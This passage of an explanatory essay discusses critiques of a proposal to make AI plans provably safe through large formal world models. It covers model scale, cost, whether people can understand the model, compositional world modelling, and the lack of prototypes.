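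This difficulty comes from detail missing from the model, not from ontology identification, since people know what each variable means. The proof therefore doesn't need ELK when people write the model, but a solution to ELK would still help them check for what the proof leaves out. If they could trust the planner's answer to "Will this plan cause any harm that the model doesn't show?", they could find out about the vapour before carrying out the plan.

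### Scale, cost and understanding

Critics also doubt that people could build a model of the necessary size. Kolly and Segerie think it might need to include a large part of human knowledge. They would leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because a system that passed verification would avoid risky physics experiments. Even so, no computer can simulate a room molecule by molecule, since the air in a small office contains about 10²⁷ molecules. Each scale therefore needs its own theory, and it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human society the model would have to include.

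Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible, and also doubted that the approach could prove even a robot factory safe. Kolly and Segerie mention the task of reviewing 2 million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. If specialists spent an hour per paper checking what an AI system had extracted, the work would take about 1,100 person-years. That is feasible for an international project, but the estimate leaves out the harder work of making the extracted pieces fit together.

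It is more doubtful whether people would understand the resulting model. Kolly and Segerie expect people to verify it line by line, and it would use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions. They report that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, claims that only three people in the world fully understand her series of articles on it.

Dalrymple answers that people can review very large formal texts if they divide the work. Dalrymple says at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. The plan would similarly divide changes to the model into small patches, each of which one expert in the field can fully understand. Good formal descriptions might also be surprisingly short.

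The comparison with code gives more reason to think that people could write a very large model than that its sections would fit together. A heating engineer and a burns specialist could each fully understand their own section but use T for the temperature of different parts of the nozzle, a mismatch like the one between the Mars Climate Orbiter's two programs.

Another critic argued that the full model would have too many states for any verifier, so the result would depend on how well somebody had simplified it. Dalrymple replied that a verifier can compute, in finite time, valid probability bounds for a model with infinitely many states. The bounds might be too loose to justify using a policy, in which case people would not deploy it. But Dalrymple conceded that existing methods probably won't scale well, and that better ones will depend on a good framework for compositional world modelling.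 Dalrymple thought this was "the hard part" and recommended working on it first.

Compositional world modelling means building a large model from smaller ones of different kinds. For the arm, engineers would have to combine continuous equations for motion and heat with models of a controller that acts in discrete steps and of the range of possible human behaviour. A shared framework would have to specify how these models exchange quantities and what a proof about one model implies for the whole. It could check some of the links between levels, but people would still have to decide what a variable such as T stands for.

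About two years after the explanation appeared, one of its two authors reviewed the plan's progress and said the main concern was the complete lack of prototypes. The explanation had proposed a small video game as a test, but nobody had built it. According to a later comment, ARIA has since invited proposals to try the approach in a video game. Researchers could use such a prototype to test the claim about human understanding by hiding mistakes in a model drafted by AI systems and counting how many the reviewers found.
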